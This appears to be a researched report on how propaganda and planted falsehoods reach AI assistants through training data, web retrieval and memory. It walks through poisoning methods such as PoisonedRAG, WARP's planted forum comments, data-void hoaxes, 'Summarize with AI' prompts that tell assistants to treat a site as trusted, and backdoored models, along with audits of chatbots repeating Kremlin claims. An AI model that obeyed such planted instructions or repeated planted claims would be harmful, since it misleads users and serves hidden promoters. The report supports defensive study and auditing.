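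The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline* on April 7, 2026. The paper reports that Common Crawl had archived 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site by November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a directory of its pages for crawlers, which makes them easy to collect.

Forty thousand pages would still be only 0.002 percent of a single Common Crawl release, which contains about 2 billion items. DFRLab predicts that the material will "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That may happen on subjects that few other sites cover, but the number of pages isn't enough to show that it will.

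To find out whether propaganda had got as far as a model's weights, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. They used the base version, which has had no post-training. The results varied widely:

- An article from January 2023 by the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, came back almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
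- Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to Russia's long-running Doppelgänger campaign. The model reproduced none of that material.
- Common Crawl's copies of pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, were empty, because the pages load their text with scripts. Press releases that the network distributed as plain text did reach the model. It could complete one about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War, and it knew the telephone numbers of some of the network's clients.

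Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed, so the audit couldn't test whether any model has learned from them. DFRLab describes Llama 3.1 as about two generations behind the leading models of April 2026. Meta also filters its data before training, which may be why the Doppelgänger pages left no trace.

The recitation test shows whether some texts got into the training data, but it is much weaker evidence of their effect on answers. A model can complete RT's text from its first sentence and still tell a user who asks that the story is false. Another model may have learned an article's claims from many paraphrases without being able to recite it. The bushfire experiment is a small example of this, since the story persisted after the exact number was lost.

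### State media can influence models without any attack on AI

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether governments that control their own press also influence AI. They ran six studies, most of them about China.

The first study searched CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for Chinese state media. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, contained text that matched articles scripted or curated by the state. That was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. The second study gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models supplied the second half 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases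 from ordinary Chinese web pages. The state media phrases were presumably in the models' training data.

In the third study, an experiment, researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on state media and asked it in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had less effect, according to *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a summary from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs. The change also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

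The fourth and fifth studies tested commercial models with the researchers' own political questions and with questions from real users. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of cases. The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. For countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English.

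Most of these tests took place in 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the main ones on newer models. All of them still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries was −0.89 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The newer models also completed phrases from state media considerably more often.

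Only the Llama experiment isolates a cause. The commercial models' answers could differ between languages for other reasons. For example, private citizens who live under censorship may also write differently, or companies may handle languages differently in post-training. Favourable answers may also be true. Still, the explanation fits all six studies, and the influence appears in products that people use, whereas no poisoning experiment has shown an effect in such products.

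*Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that researchers suspect state media's influence on language models is a by-product of how developers train them rather than a deliberate effort at manipulation. This influence suggests that a government can sway models through sheer volume if, for years, it can get newspapers, apps and ordinary websites to repeat the same phrases. A marketing firm or a small group of propagandists couldn't easily do the same in Chinese or English, but they might manage it in a language with few web pages.

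Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media already supply a substantial share of the web text in several such languages. They searched FineWeb, a large public dataset already filtered for quality, and found 118 million articles from state-run or state-funded outlets. These outlets account for only about 0.2 percent of pages in English, but 17.8 percent in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. Most of those pages come from outlets whose editorial line the state controls, rather than independent public broadcasters.

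The mixture of state media pages has also changed in English. The share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, which exaggerates the rise a little. With the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. They attribute the latest jump, which began in late 2024, to publishers blocking crawlers. The number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. When a publisher opts out, it protects its own work but slightly increases propaganda's share of the remaining pages.

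### Keeping falsehoods out

Removing a false page before training takes much less work than undoing its effects afterwards. A developer can exclude a whole website in seconds once somebody has identified it as propaganda, and there's little reason to keep the Pravda network in any dataset. However, most automatic filters screen for spam, abuse and poor writing, so they can miss a fluent article that gives the wrong turnout for a real-looking election.

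Blocking websites also fails once other sites repeat their claims. According to Princeton SPIA, Chinese state phrases circulate through reposts and ordinary web pages until they look like part of general opinion. Blocking can also do a lot of harm where text is scarce. Removing every controlled outlet from the Uyghur data would delete about 10 percent of its pages, including plenty of accurate reporting on weather, sport and local events. A developer might do better to keep these pages to teach the model the language, but give them less weight and add independent sources.

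Graf and colleagues propose three filters for comments and other text that outsiders can add to a page. Developers could separate comments from articles and judge them by a stricter standard. They could give less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in, and they could compare copies of the same page from different dates and flag any text added between them. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post. None of these measures would catch a propagandist who owns the website.

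The second and third filters depend on provenance records, which show where each document came from, when the crawler copied it and how the developer processed it. These records don't show whether a claim is true. They are most useful after somebody exposes a propaganda network, when the developer needs to know which of its pages went into which models. They work badly for recirculated claims, because the record for a repost names the site that reposted it, not the ministry that wrote the original.

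Outsiders can search public archives and datasets for propaganda before the next model learns from it, as DFRLab and Li's team did. DFRLab recommends regular audits, particularly to help smaller developers, who rely more on public data and filter it less. But outsiders can't audit the private datasets of the largest companies, whose assistants reach the most people. The Nature paper calls for companies to disclose what their models learn from. Full disclosure would also help attackers, who can use published filters to check whether a planted text will pass, as Graf and colleagues point out.

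Developers can also examine the finished model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 deliberately poisoned models so that defenders can practise finding hidden triggers from a model's weights, without seeing its training data. This may help against backdoors like those Souly's team planted. A false belief without a trigger can't be found this way, and someone has to ask the model about the right subject to notice it.

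### Whether only a full retrain can repair a poisoned model

When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned model further on clean text, its language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They thought that continued clean training might eventually remove some backdoors altogether, but they didn't show how long that would take. Their results are evidence against DFRLab's claim, made directly after citing the experiment, that once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain".

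Developers can also make a model unlearn particular documents by adjusting its weights in the opposite direction from normal training. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applied this method to models that summarise text. Unlearning about 1,000 poisoned examples took 30 to 40 minutes on a single graphics processor and hardly changed the quality of the summaries. However, these were specialised models, and the method needs a list of the poisoned examples.

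Compiling that list is the difficult part. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods deteriorate rapidly when developers have identified less than 80 percent of the manipulated data. It notes that retraining from scratch has the same weakness. The new model will learn again from any poisoned documents the developer hasn't found.

The most direct repair is to teach the model the truth, and Tian and Rizoiu tested how well that works. They first trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Further training on text that didn't mention the affected countries didn't help, and in one experiment false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. This doesn't contradict the weakening of the backdoor, because the two experiments planted different things, but it means developers can't rely on clean text to remove a false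 fact. Training on the correct capitals worked much better, at least on the surface. Corrected models preferred the right capital in 96 to 100 percent of direct comparisons.

The researchers then tested whether the models could use what they had learned in a game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, relying only on a model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. With answers from a model that had learned the falsehoods and then been corrected, the program picked the right city 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With answers from a model that had received the same correction but never seen the falsehoods, it picked the right city 88.4 percent of the time. The wrong picks were mostly not the planted capitals, because the first model's answers had become close to random. The correction had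 restored the fact in one form but left the model unable to use it in another.

That severe damage occurred when false statements replaced true ones. An insider could make that replacement, but someone who publishes on the web can only add falsehoods alongside the truth. When the experiment was run with falsehoods added this way, the correction again restored the direct answers, and the model picked the right city 82.7 percent of the time. Both results come from a handful of runs on small models. They suggest that retraining is more likely to be necessary after sabotage within a company than after ordinary propaganda, and that developers should test a repaired model on tasks as well as on questions.

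According to Kowatek, Oermann's team tried better instructions, additional post-training and retrieval on their poisoned medical models, and none of these improved the answers. They had more success screening the answers with a program that compared medical statements with a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. The program caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, but that figure doesn't measure false alarms, and few subjects outside medicine have such a database. If journalists have already exposed a single false claim, though, a company could block or correct the answer within hours and leave the weights unchanged until it trains its next model.

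## Planting falsehoods in the pages assistants look up

An assistant that searches the web can repeat the turnout figure from the border region's invented vote as soon as a search engine finds a page containing it, sometimes within hours. The agents who invented the vote don't have to wait for a company to train a new model.

### From question to answer

Retrieval has five steps, and a planted page can drop out at any of them. The assistant first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. If a user asks whether people in the region really voted, the assistant might search for the region's name with "referendum", "turnout" or "observers". Research modes, which write long reports with citations, may issue dozens of queries, and an attacker can't know their wording in advance.

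A search engine then looks up each query in its index, a stored record of the pages its crawler has visited, and returns a ranked list. A page the crawler hasn't visited can't appear in the list.

Next, software selects what the model will read. Many systems convert the question and each candidate passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. If *q* is the list for the question and *t* the list for a passage, a common measure of their similarity is

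(*q* · *t*) / (|*q*| |*t*|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The system keeps the few passages with the highest scores. The score measures relevance, not truth, so an invented report about the referendum can score as well as a genuine one.

The software copies the selected text into the model's input, next to the question and the system prompt. It may copy whole pages, short passages or only the two-line snippets from the search results. The model then writes an answer, usually with links. The search engine DuckDuckGo says its AI summaries, called Search Assist, always link to one or two sources. With so few sources, a single bad page can supply most of an answer.

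### Why obscure and new subjects are the easiest targets

In a data void, a planted page has little competition in the search results, so the model reads little that contradicts it. In the experiment with a shared store of notes, models almost always repeated a false claim when nothing in the store contradicted it.

*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) compares how chatbots handled two stories from the war in Ukraine. NewsGuard, the ratings company where Sadeghi works, asked ten chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists from many countries had covered. All except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen and reported that he had died in a missile strike. Before then, searches for the name found only an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Several chatbots repeated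 the Russian story as fact.

Small languages have more voids, or subjects with little reliable coverage. Sadeghi reports that tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially likely to cite the Pravda network in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Breaking news has the same weakness for a few hours or days, because propagandists can publish immediately while reporters are still checking what happened.

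Obscurity also limits the damage, because people probably ask few questions about subjects that have little written about them. Breaking news is the main exception, because public interest rises before reliable pages exist. An attacker can also advertise an invented name or phrase on social media so that people look it up.

### Two hoaxes that fooled public assistants

In February 2026 a BBC journalist published a blog post with invented claims about their own talent for eating hot dogs. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claims, but Anthropic's Claude was not. The Google products were the Gemini app and AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the organisation's record of AI incidents.

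The experiment is good evidence that planting a falsehood can be easy, since it took one author, one page and no special access. But the subject was an almost perfect data void, because nobody else had written about the journalist's hot dog record or had a reason to dispute it. The result can't be extended to subjects with many reliable pages. The experiment also doesn't show why Claude did better, though Claude may have searched differently or treated the blog as less reliable.

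On May 15 Google edited its spam policies to say that they cover AI answers. According to PPC Land (2026), the edit introduced no new rules. Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. The BBC's follow-up, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), quotes a Google spokesperson who called the edit a clarification and denied any change in approach. That same week, a search marketing specialist repeated the trick and got Google to tell people that he was good at building sandcastles. Two other interviewees had noticed changes in recent months suggesting that Google and other companies were experimenting with solutions.

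The threat of removal should deter a business that depends on Google for customers, but it matters much less to a propagandist with hundreds of disposable websites.

Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum created in January 2026, post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will absorb them. One post, quoted in *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026), claimed that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after catching it from Vice President JD Vance, who had also died, "aged 205". A site called WKNA49 then published the story as news. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist told users that Trump was dead, citing WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and it corrected the answer.

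Retrieval is a much more likely explanation for DuckDuckGo's false answer than training on the Reddit posts. The answer linked to the false article and appeared within three weeks of Trump's supposed death, and nothing suggests the company needed a new model to correct it. Gray, however, writes that DuckDuckGo's language model absorbed the posts, and the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) also calls the episode data poisoning.

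A question about an invented event can lead to a data void even when the person involved is famous. Millions of pages mention Trump, but reputable newspapers don't normally publish articles stating that he hasn't died of rabies.

### What the laboratory attacks assume

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, combines a language model with a search step. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose a set of questions and a false answer to each, such as "Tim Cook" for the question of who runs OpenAI. They then wrote texts to plant the false answers. To meet the retrieval condition, a text had to resemble the question closely enough for the software to select it. To meet the generation condition, it had to lead the model to give the false answer when the model read that text alone. These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question matches it perfectly but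 supplies no answer, so the researchers gave each text one part for each condition.

In one setting, adding five planted texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 passages led the system to give the false answer to 97 percent of the questions. The assumed attacker could add texts but couldn't read the database or put test questions to the search software or the model.

Five texts are about 0.0002 percent of that database, but the percentage hardly matters because a model answering a question reads only the few passages that the software selects, whereas a model in training processes the whole dataset. If the software selects five passages, five planted texts can displace every genuine one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticises most earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker can insert enough poisoned texts per question to outnumber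 the correct ones.

This setting resembles a company's internal document assistant, or a chatbot that reads only an encyclopedia anyone can edit, much more than it resembles ChatGPT searching the web. The 97 percent measures how well an attack works when the attacker already has access to the database, knows the question and doesn't have to get past a search engine's ranking or spam controls.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) designed a more realistic attack called Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). The attacker adds a comment to a page that assistants already retrieve, instead of creating a page and hoping that search engines rank it highly. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research tools. User-generated pages, most of them on Reddit, made up 17 to 23 percent of the pages that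 the tools retrieved. The same user-generated pages often came up for differently worded questions on a topic. One tool retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

For each tool and topic, the researchers took the user-generated page that came up most often and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. They changed only the copy that reached the tool, so nothing false appeared on the live web. The tools read search snippets of about 25 words, not whole pages. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each event happened.

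| Tool | Altered page reached the tool | Report cited the page | Report named the invented product or business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 60.6 | 30.7 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 34.4 | 21.7 |

The last column is the product of two probabilities. Co-STORM received the altered page in 60.6 percent of runs and named the invented business in 50.6 percent of those, so the overall rate is 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307. (The abstract gives 38 to 51 percent as the share of reports that cited the planted text. According to the detailed results, that range is the share that named the invention when the altered page had reached the tool.)

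Reading whole threads helped only a little. In a separate test, the researchers altered three pages per topic and gave the tools full Reddit discussions. The planted text made up at most 4 percent of what the tools retrieved, but the invention still appeared in the reports in 30 to 53 percent of the runs that included an altered page.

The attack's success varied widely by subject. When the altered page reached them, Co-STORM recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 67 percent of reports and STORM did so in all of them. For an invented cryptocurrency, the figures were 30 percent for Co-STORM and zero for STORM. The attack never began for weight-loss supplements because hardly any user-generated page came up repeatedly in the search results. The researchers think sources such as health authorities' websites dominated those results.

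After press coverage of an early draft, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks there. The researchers then tested 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, and Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports.

WARP's test is closer to an attack on a public assistant than PoisonedRAG's because it uses current search results and only the access that anyone has. Several of its conditions still favoured the attack. The model that wrote the reports, GPT-4o-mini, was small and is now old. The researchers chose topics on which people often consult forums, and they didn't test whether moderators would delete the comment or how soon a search engine would index it.

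They also didn't attack commercial research tools, because that would have meant publishing falsehoods on the live web, but they did count the tools' citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1 percent of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's tool may therefore be harder to reach through forums, although it could have read such pages without citing them.

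### Paying for a place in the answer

Most people who try to influence AI answers probably want to sell something. Marketers call the work generative engine optimisation (GEO) or answer engine optimisation (AEO), after the older trade of search engine optimisation. Some of this work is harmless. In a May 2026 guide for website owners who want to appear in its AI answers, Google (2026) recommends original, useful content and corrects common misconceptions about GEO.

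Other firms plant advertising that looks like ordinary conversation. 404 Media, a technology news site, reports that Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors are seeing a flood of promotions from brands, which choose those sites because AI tools cite them often. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that r/poisonai's methods work much like the brands' methods. Reddit told Gray that recent improvements to its filters had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments.

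A propagandist can hire people who plant product recommendations in the pages assistants look up, and use their techniques to plant political claims. Those claims are harder to notice among thousands of planted recommendations.

Some companies have tried to make a recommendation last beyond a single answer. Microsoft (2026) found websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Besides asking for a summary, the request includes an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that note, it can favour the site in later conversations. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

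In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive instructions were meant to write complete advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Companies need little skill to copy the idea because there is free software for making the buttons.

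These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved a note. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. Fifty instructions are weak evidence for Microsoft's suggestion that the technique is already widespread, although email would reveal only some of the instructions in use.

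Memory poisoning reaches fewer people than a planted page, because each person has to click. But it can affect answers on subjects the attacker never wrote about. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that has learned to treat one news outlet as the most reliable and takes every news summary from it. It also warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust strangers' comments there.

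### Keeping planted pages out of answers

The simplest defence is a blocklist of websites that the assistant may not use. It works against a known site until the operator opens another, and, as with training data, it doesn't stop copies of the story on other sites. According to Sadeghi, some chatbots in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit had stopped citing the Pravda network but repeated the same claims from other propaganda sites. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in concluding that blocklists are insufficient, because it sells AI companies a list of false claims to check answers against. But the Pravda network does mostly republish other outlets' material, so blocking it leaves the original sources available.

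A company could instead block whole categories of site. When Zhang and colleagues removed eight user-generated platforms from Co-STORM's results, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. They concluded that blocking stops the attack but lowers quality, though the measured quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They point out that these scores mostly reflect how good the writing is, so they could fail to show the loss of first-hand experience that people look for in forums. Blocking Reddit also wouldn't have stopped the hot dog hoax, which began on a blog.

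Source ranking is less drastic, because it puts reputable pages first without excluding the rest. Attackers respond by using sites that already have a good reputation. Google's policies prohibit buying an expired website for its old standing and placing unrelated advertising on a respected site, which suggests that both practices are common. Ranking also helps only when better pages exist. In a data void, the planted page may rank first because there are no other pages on the topic.

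Screening the text itself has worked badly so far. One standard filter flags text that is improbable according to a language model, since some older attacks used near-gibberish. WARP's planted sentences were more fluent than real Reddit comments, so this filter would have removed genuine posts and kept the false ones. Having a language model judge every retrieved page would have increased the number of times each research tool ran a model by 33 to 61 percent, or by 7 to 11 percent if it judged only user-generated pages. The researchers calculated that increase but didn't test how many planted comments this method would catch.

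An assistant can also warn users when an answer has little support. "Only one website reports this" would have been a fair label for both the hot dog record and the president's death. To produce that label, the software has to check whether each page supports the claim. Counting links isn't enough, because one of the two links in DuckDuckGo's answer was irrelevant. Even then, the border region's agents could get past the warning with several hundred pages, unless the assistant also recognised that the pages weren't independent.

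Declining to answer is the safest response to a data void, but it also withholds the most true answers, because plenty of facts, such as the opening hours of a village museum, appear on only one website. A company could set a stricter standard for subjects where a false answer does more harm, such as deaths, elections and medicines. Google has already chosen to withhold some answers. In 2024 its AI Overviews feature recommended putting glue on pizza, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Google's *AI Overviews* explained that the company had since restricted the kinds of query that produce a summary and limited its use of satire and user-generated content.

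No single measure covers every case. Blocklists suit known propaganda networks, and ranking helps on subjects with good sources. For new or obscure subjects, an assistant needs to recognise that it has too little evidence and tell the user so.

### Why retrieval is easier to repair than training data

A planted page stays outside the model, so removing its influence requires no retraining. If DuckDuckGo excludes WKNA49, the site won't influence Search Assist's next answer. The links in an answer also show investigators which page to exclude, whereas finding the responsible documents is the hardest part of repairing a poisoned model. If excluding a page turns out to be a mistake, the company can restore it just as quickly.

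The repair may still be incomplete. Unless the page's owner or the platform deletes the page, each company has to correct its own product. A crawler may also have already saved the page for a future training dataset. Removing a website from search results doesn't delete memories an assistant has saved about it. Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's stored memories and delete any they don't recognise.

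Attackers can also start again as easily as companies can make corrections, as the sandcastle trick showed. And companies can correct a falsehood only after somebody notices it. The hot dog and rabies stories came to light because the people who planted them wanted attention or because the claims were absurd. A plausible lie on a dull subject can last much longer. Zhang and colleagues recall a case discovered in 2022, in which a single editor had written hundreds of fake articles about Russian history for Chinese Wikipedia. Some had stood for more than a decade.

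## How often assistants repeat planted propaganda

The hot dog and rabies hoaxes are evidence that a planted page can fool an assistant, but they don't measure how often real propaganda does. To find out, researchers ask assistants about claims from known propaganda operations and count the answers that repeat the claims or cite the sites behind them. Published rates range from 5 to about 70 percent, mainly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things.

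### A propaganda network with hardly any readers

Most of this research began with the Pravda network, a group of sites with names such as NATO.News-Pravda.com. The network started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Software copies all its articles from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them and posts them on dozens of sites. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted 182 domains and subdomains aimed at 74 countries and regions.

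The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. Its researchers counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours and scaled up to the network's 97 distinct sites. The estimate is rough, because one Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. It is also probably too low, because the site aimed at the United States wasn't in the sample and published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. Output later grew to as many as 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, according to Institute for Strategic Dialogue figures reported by Pulse-Z.

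Few people read the network's sites. NewsGuard found that one English-language site had about 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers. The sites have no search function and are awkward to scroll. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network may have been built to feed language models, and DFRLab considers that almost certain. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

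Dougan's remark is good evidence that propagandists in Moscow had the idea, but NewsGuard doesn't identify Dougan as one of the network's operators. The American Sunlight Project also considered that the network might instead be trying to saturate the web, or to exploit people's tendency to believe a claim they see in several places. The tiny audiences could also mean that the operation is bad at reaching people and that someone in Moscow pays for volume.

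### What the audits counted

Some audits, such as NewsGuard's March 2025 audit of ten chatbots, judge the content of chatbots' answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's questions and added eight of their own in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare chatbots, AI search summaries and ordinary search links in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Miller, Perry and Devine tested claims from a single Russian front organisation in *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report for the British think tank Demos. The Global Disinformation Index looked only at data voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

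Other audits count links to certain sources, regardless of what the answer says about them. Two examples are *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), done for ISD, and *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), done for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. The largest such study is *LLM grooming, measured*, by Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) of the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga.

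| Audit | Systems | Questions | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 false claims, each asked in 3 ways | Answers repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33 percent |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 4 chatbots | 13 questions, each asked 32 times | Answers supporting a false claim; answers citing the Pravda network | 5 percent; 8 percent |
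| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 chatbots | 15 questions on Ukraine in 5 languages | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources | 18 percent |
| Siskind, March 2026 | 3 chatbots | About 180 questions on 3 conflicts | Answers citing state-aligned media from any of several countries | 57 percent |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 5 models | 50 claims in 3 languages, 3,000 answers | Answers serving the operation's aim | 16.6 percent |
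| NPR, August 2026 | 6 chatbots, 3 AI search summaries | 15 false claims, each asked in 2 ways | Answers debunking the claim | Chatbots about 75 percent; summaries fewer, but a majority |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 models | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers repeating the claim, rebutted or not | 70 and 71 percent |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 4 assistants | Latvian election, 18,263 answers | Answers citing sources that hostile states own or influence | Russian 34.6, English 9.8, Latvian 4.0 percent |

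### Leading questions and obscure claims

NewsGuard asked about each claim as a neutral user, as someone who already believed it, and as a malicious user trying to make the chatbot produce misinformation. The 33 percent is an average of all three. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG*, NewsGuard confirmed to Swiss reporters that a chatbot counted as repeating a falsehood if it merely agreed with the one in NewsGuard's prompt.

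Maristany de las Casas reports that chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions and 18 percent of answers to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view. The rate rose to 24 percent for requests that demanded support for such a view, such as one for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. In Latvia, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, 80 percent of answers to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers cited a hostile-state source, compared with 56.7 percent for a neutral question about minority-language rights.

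Someone who has seen a false story on social media may well ask a chatbot a leading question about it. NPR's testers, for example, asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six rejected the premise. But nobody outside the AI companies knows how many users ask leading questions, so an average over several styles of question isn't an estimate of what ordinary users see.

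The choice of claims matters at least as much. Miller's team took theirs from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company. One claim, described in Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), was that Ukraine uses its dead soldiers in meat products. Reputable outlets rarely rebut stories like that. GDI deliberately chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets ignored, so its 70 percent rate applies only to such data voids.

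Alyukov's team found the same effect within one experiment. Three of their 13 questions were about well-known claims that reputable media had debunked, and no answer to those three cited the Pravda network. All 34 answers that cited it were responses to NewsGuard's very specific questions or to the researchers' own questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

### Citing a source without endorsing it

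The chatbot used the Pravda links to support a false claim in only four of those 34 answers. In most of the others, it cautioned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, but in about a third it treated the network as one side in conflicting reports. It explicitly warned that a Pravda site was a source of disinformation in only one answer.

The audits score such half-measures differently. NewsGuard counted a claim repeated with a caution as misinformation, and NPR counted muddled answers as failures. When NPR tested Meta AI with a question about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, it attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation. Many readers would have stopped by then, so NPR's stricter rule seems right in this case.

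GDI found that, among answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 percent and Claude in 28 percent. Multiplying by the repetition rates gives about 34 percent of all Mistral's answers on these claims and 20 percent of Claude's. Mistral's answers to the same question also varied. GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Some answers presented the capture as fact, while others attributed it to the Russian defence ministry, added a warning, or found no evidence for it.

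Siskind's 57 percent depends on which outlets count as state-aligned. The definition covers media that follow a government's agenda and lack editorial independence. It excludes the BBC but includes Qatar's Al Jazeera, Turkey's Anadolu Agency, Singapore's Channel News Asia and the South China Morning Post. Al Jazeera alone appeared for 52 percent of questions, so the result is much weaker for a reader who considers it ordinary journalism. The list also includes Chinese embassies, the Kremlin's website and the text of China's constitution. The Kremlin is a proper source for one of Siskind's neutral questions, which asked for Russia's stated justifications for the invasion. Every question ended with an instruction to cite sources, which probably produced more links than usual.

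A link can do harm even when the answer is accurate. Siskind found that the linked articles were often more extreme than the answers citing them, so a user who clicked to check would read more extreme claims. Users may also not realise who runs the linked site. According to Defence24, only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media in the NATO centre's study named the outlet in the main text. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues nevertheless judged the answers generally factual. Their 34.6 percent figure measures how visible hostile states' sources are, not how often assistants gave Latvian voters false information.

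### Why Russian answers were different

The language gap in Latvia is too large to be explained by wording. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found a similar gap in their comparison with the 2026 Swedish election, where 20.9 percent of answers in Russian cited hostile-state sources. Defence24 reports that the rate was no higher than 0.6 percent in Swedish, English, Arabic and Somali. Arabic and Somali are also minority languages in Sweden, so minority status can't explain the Russian result.

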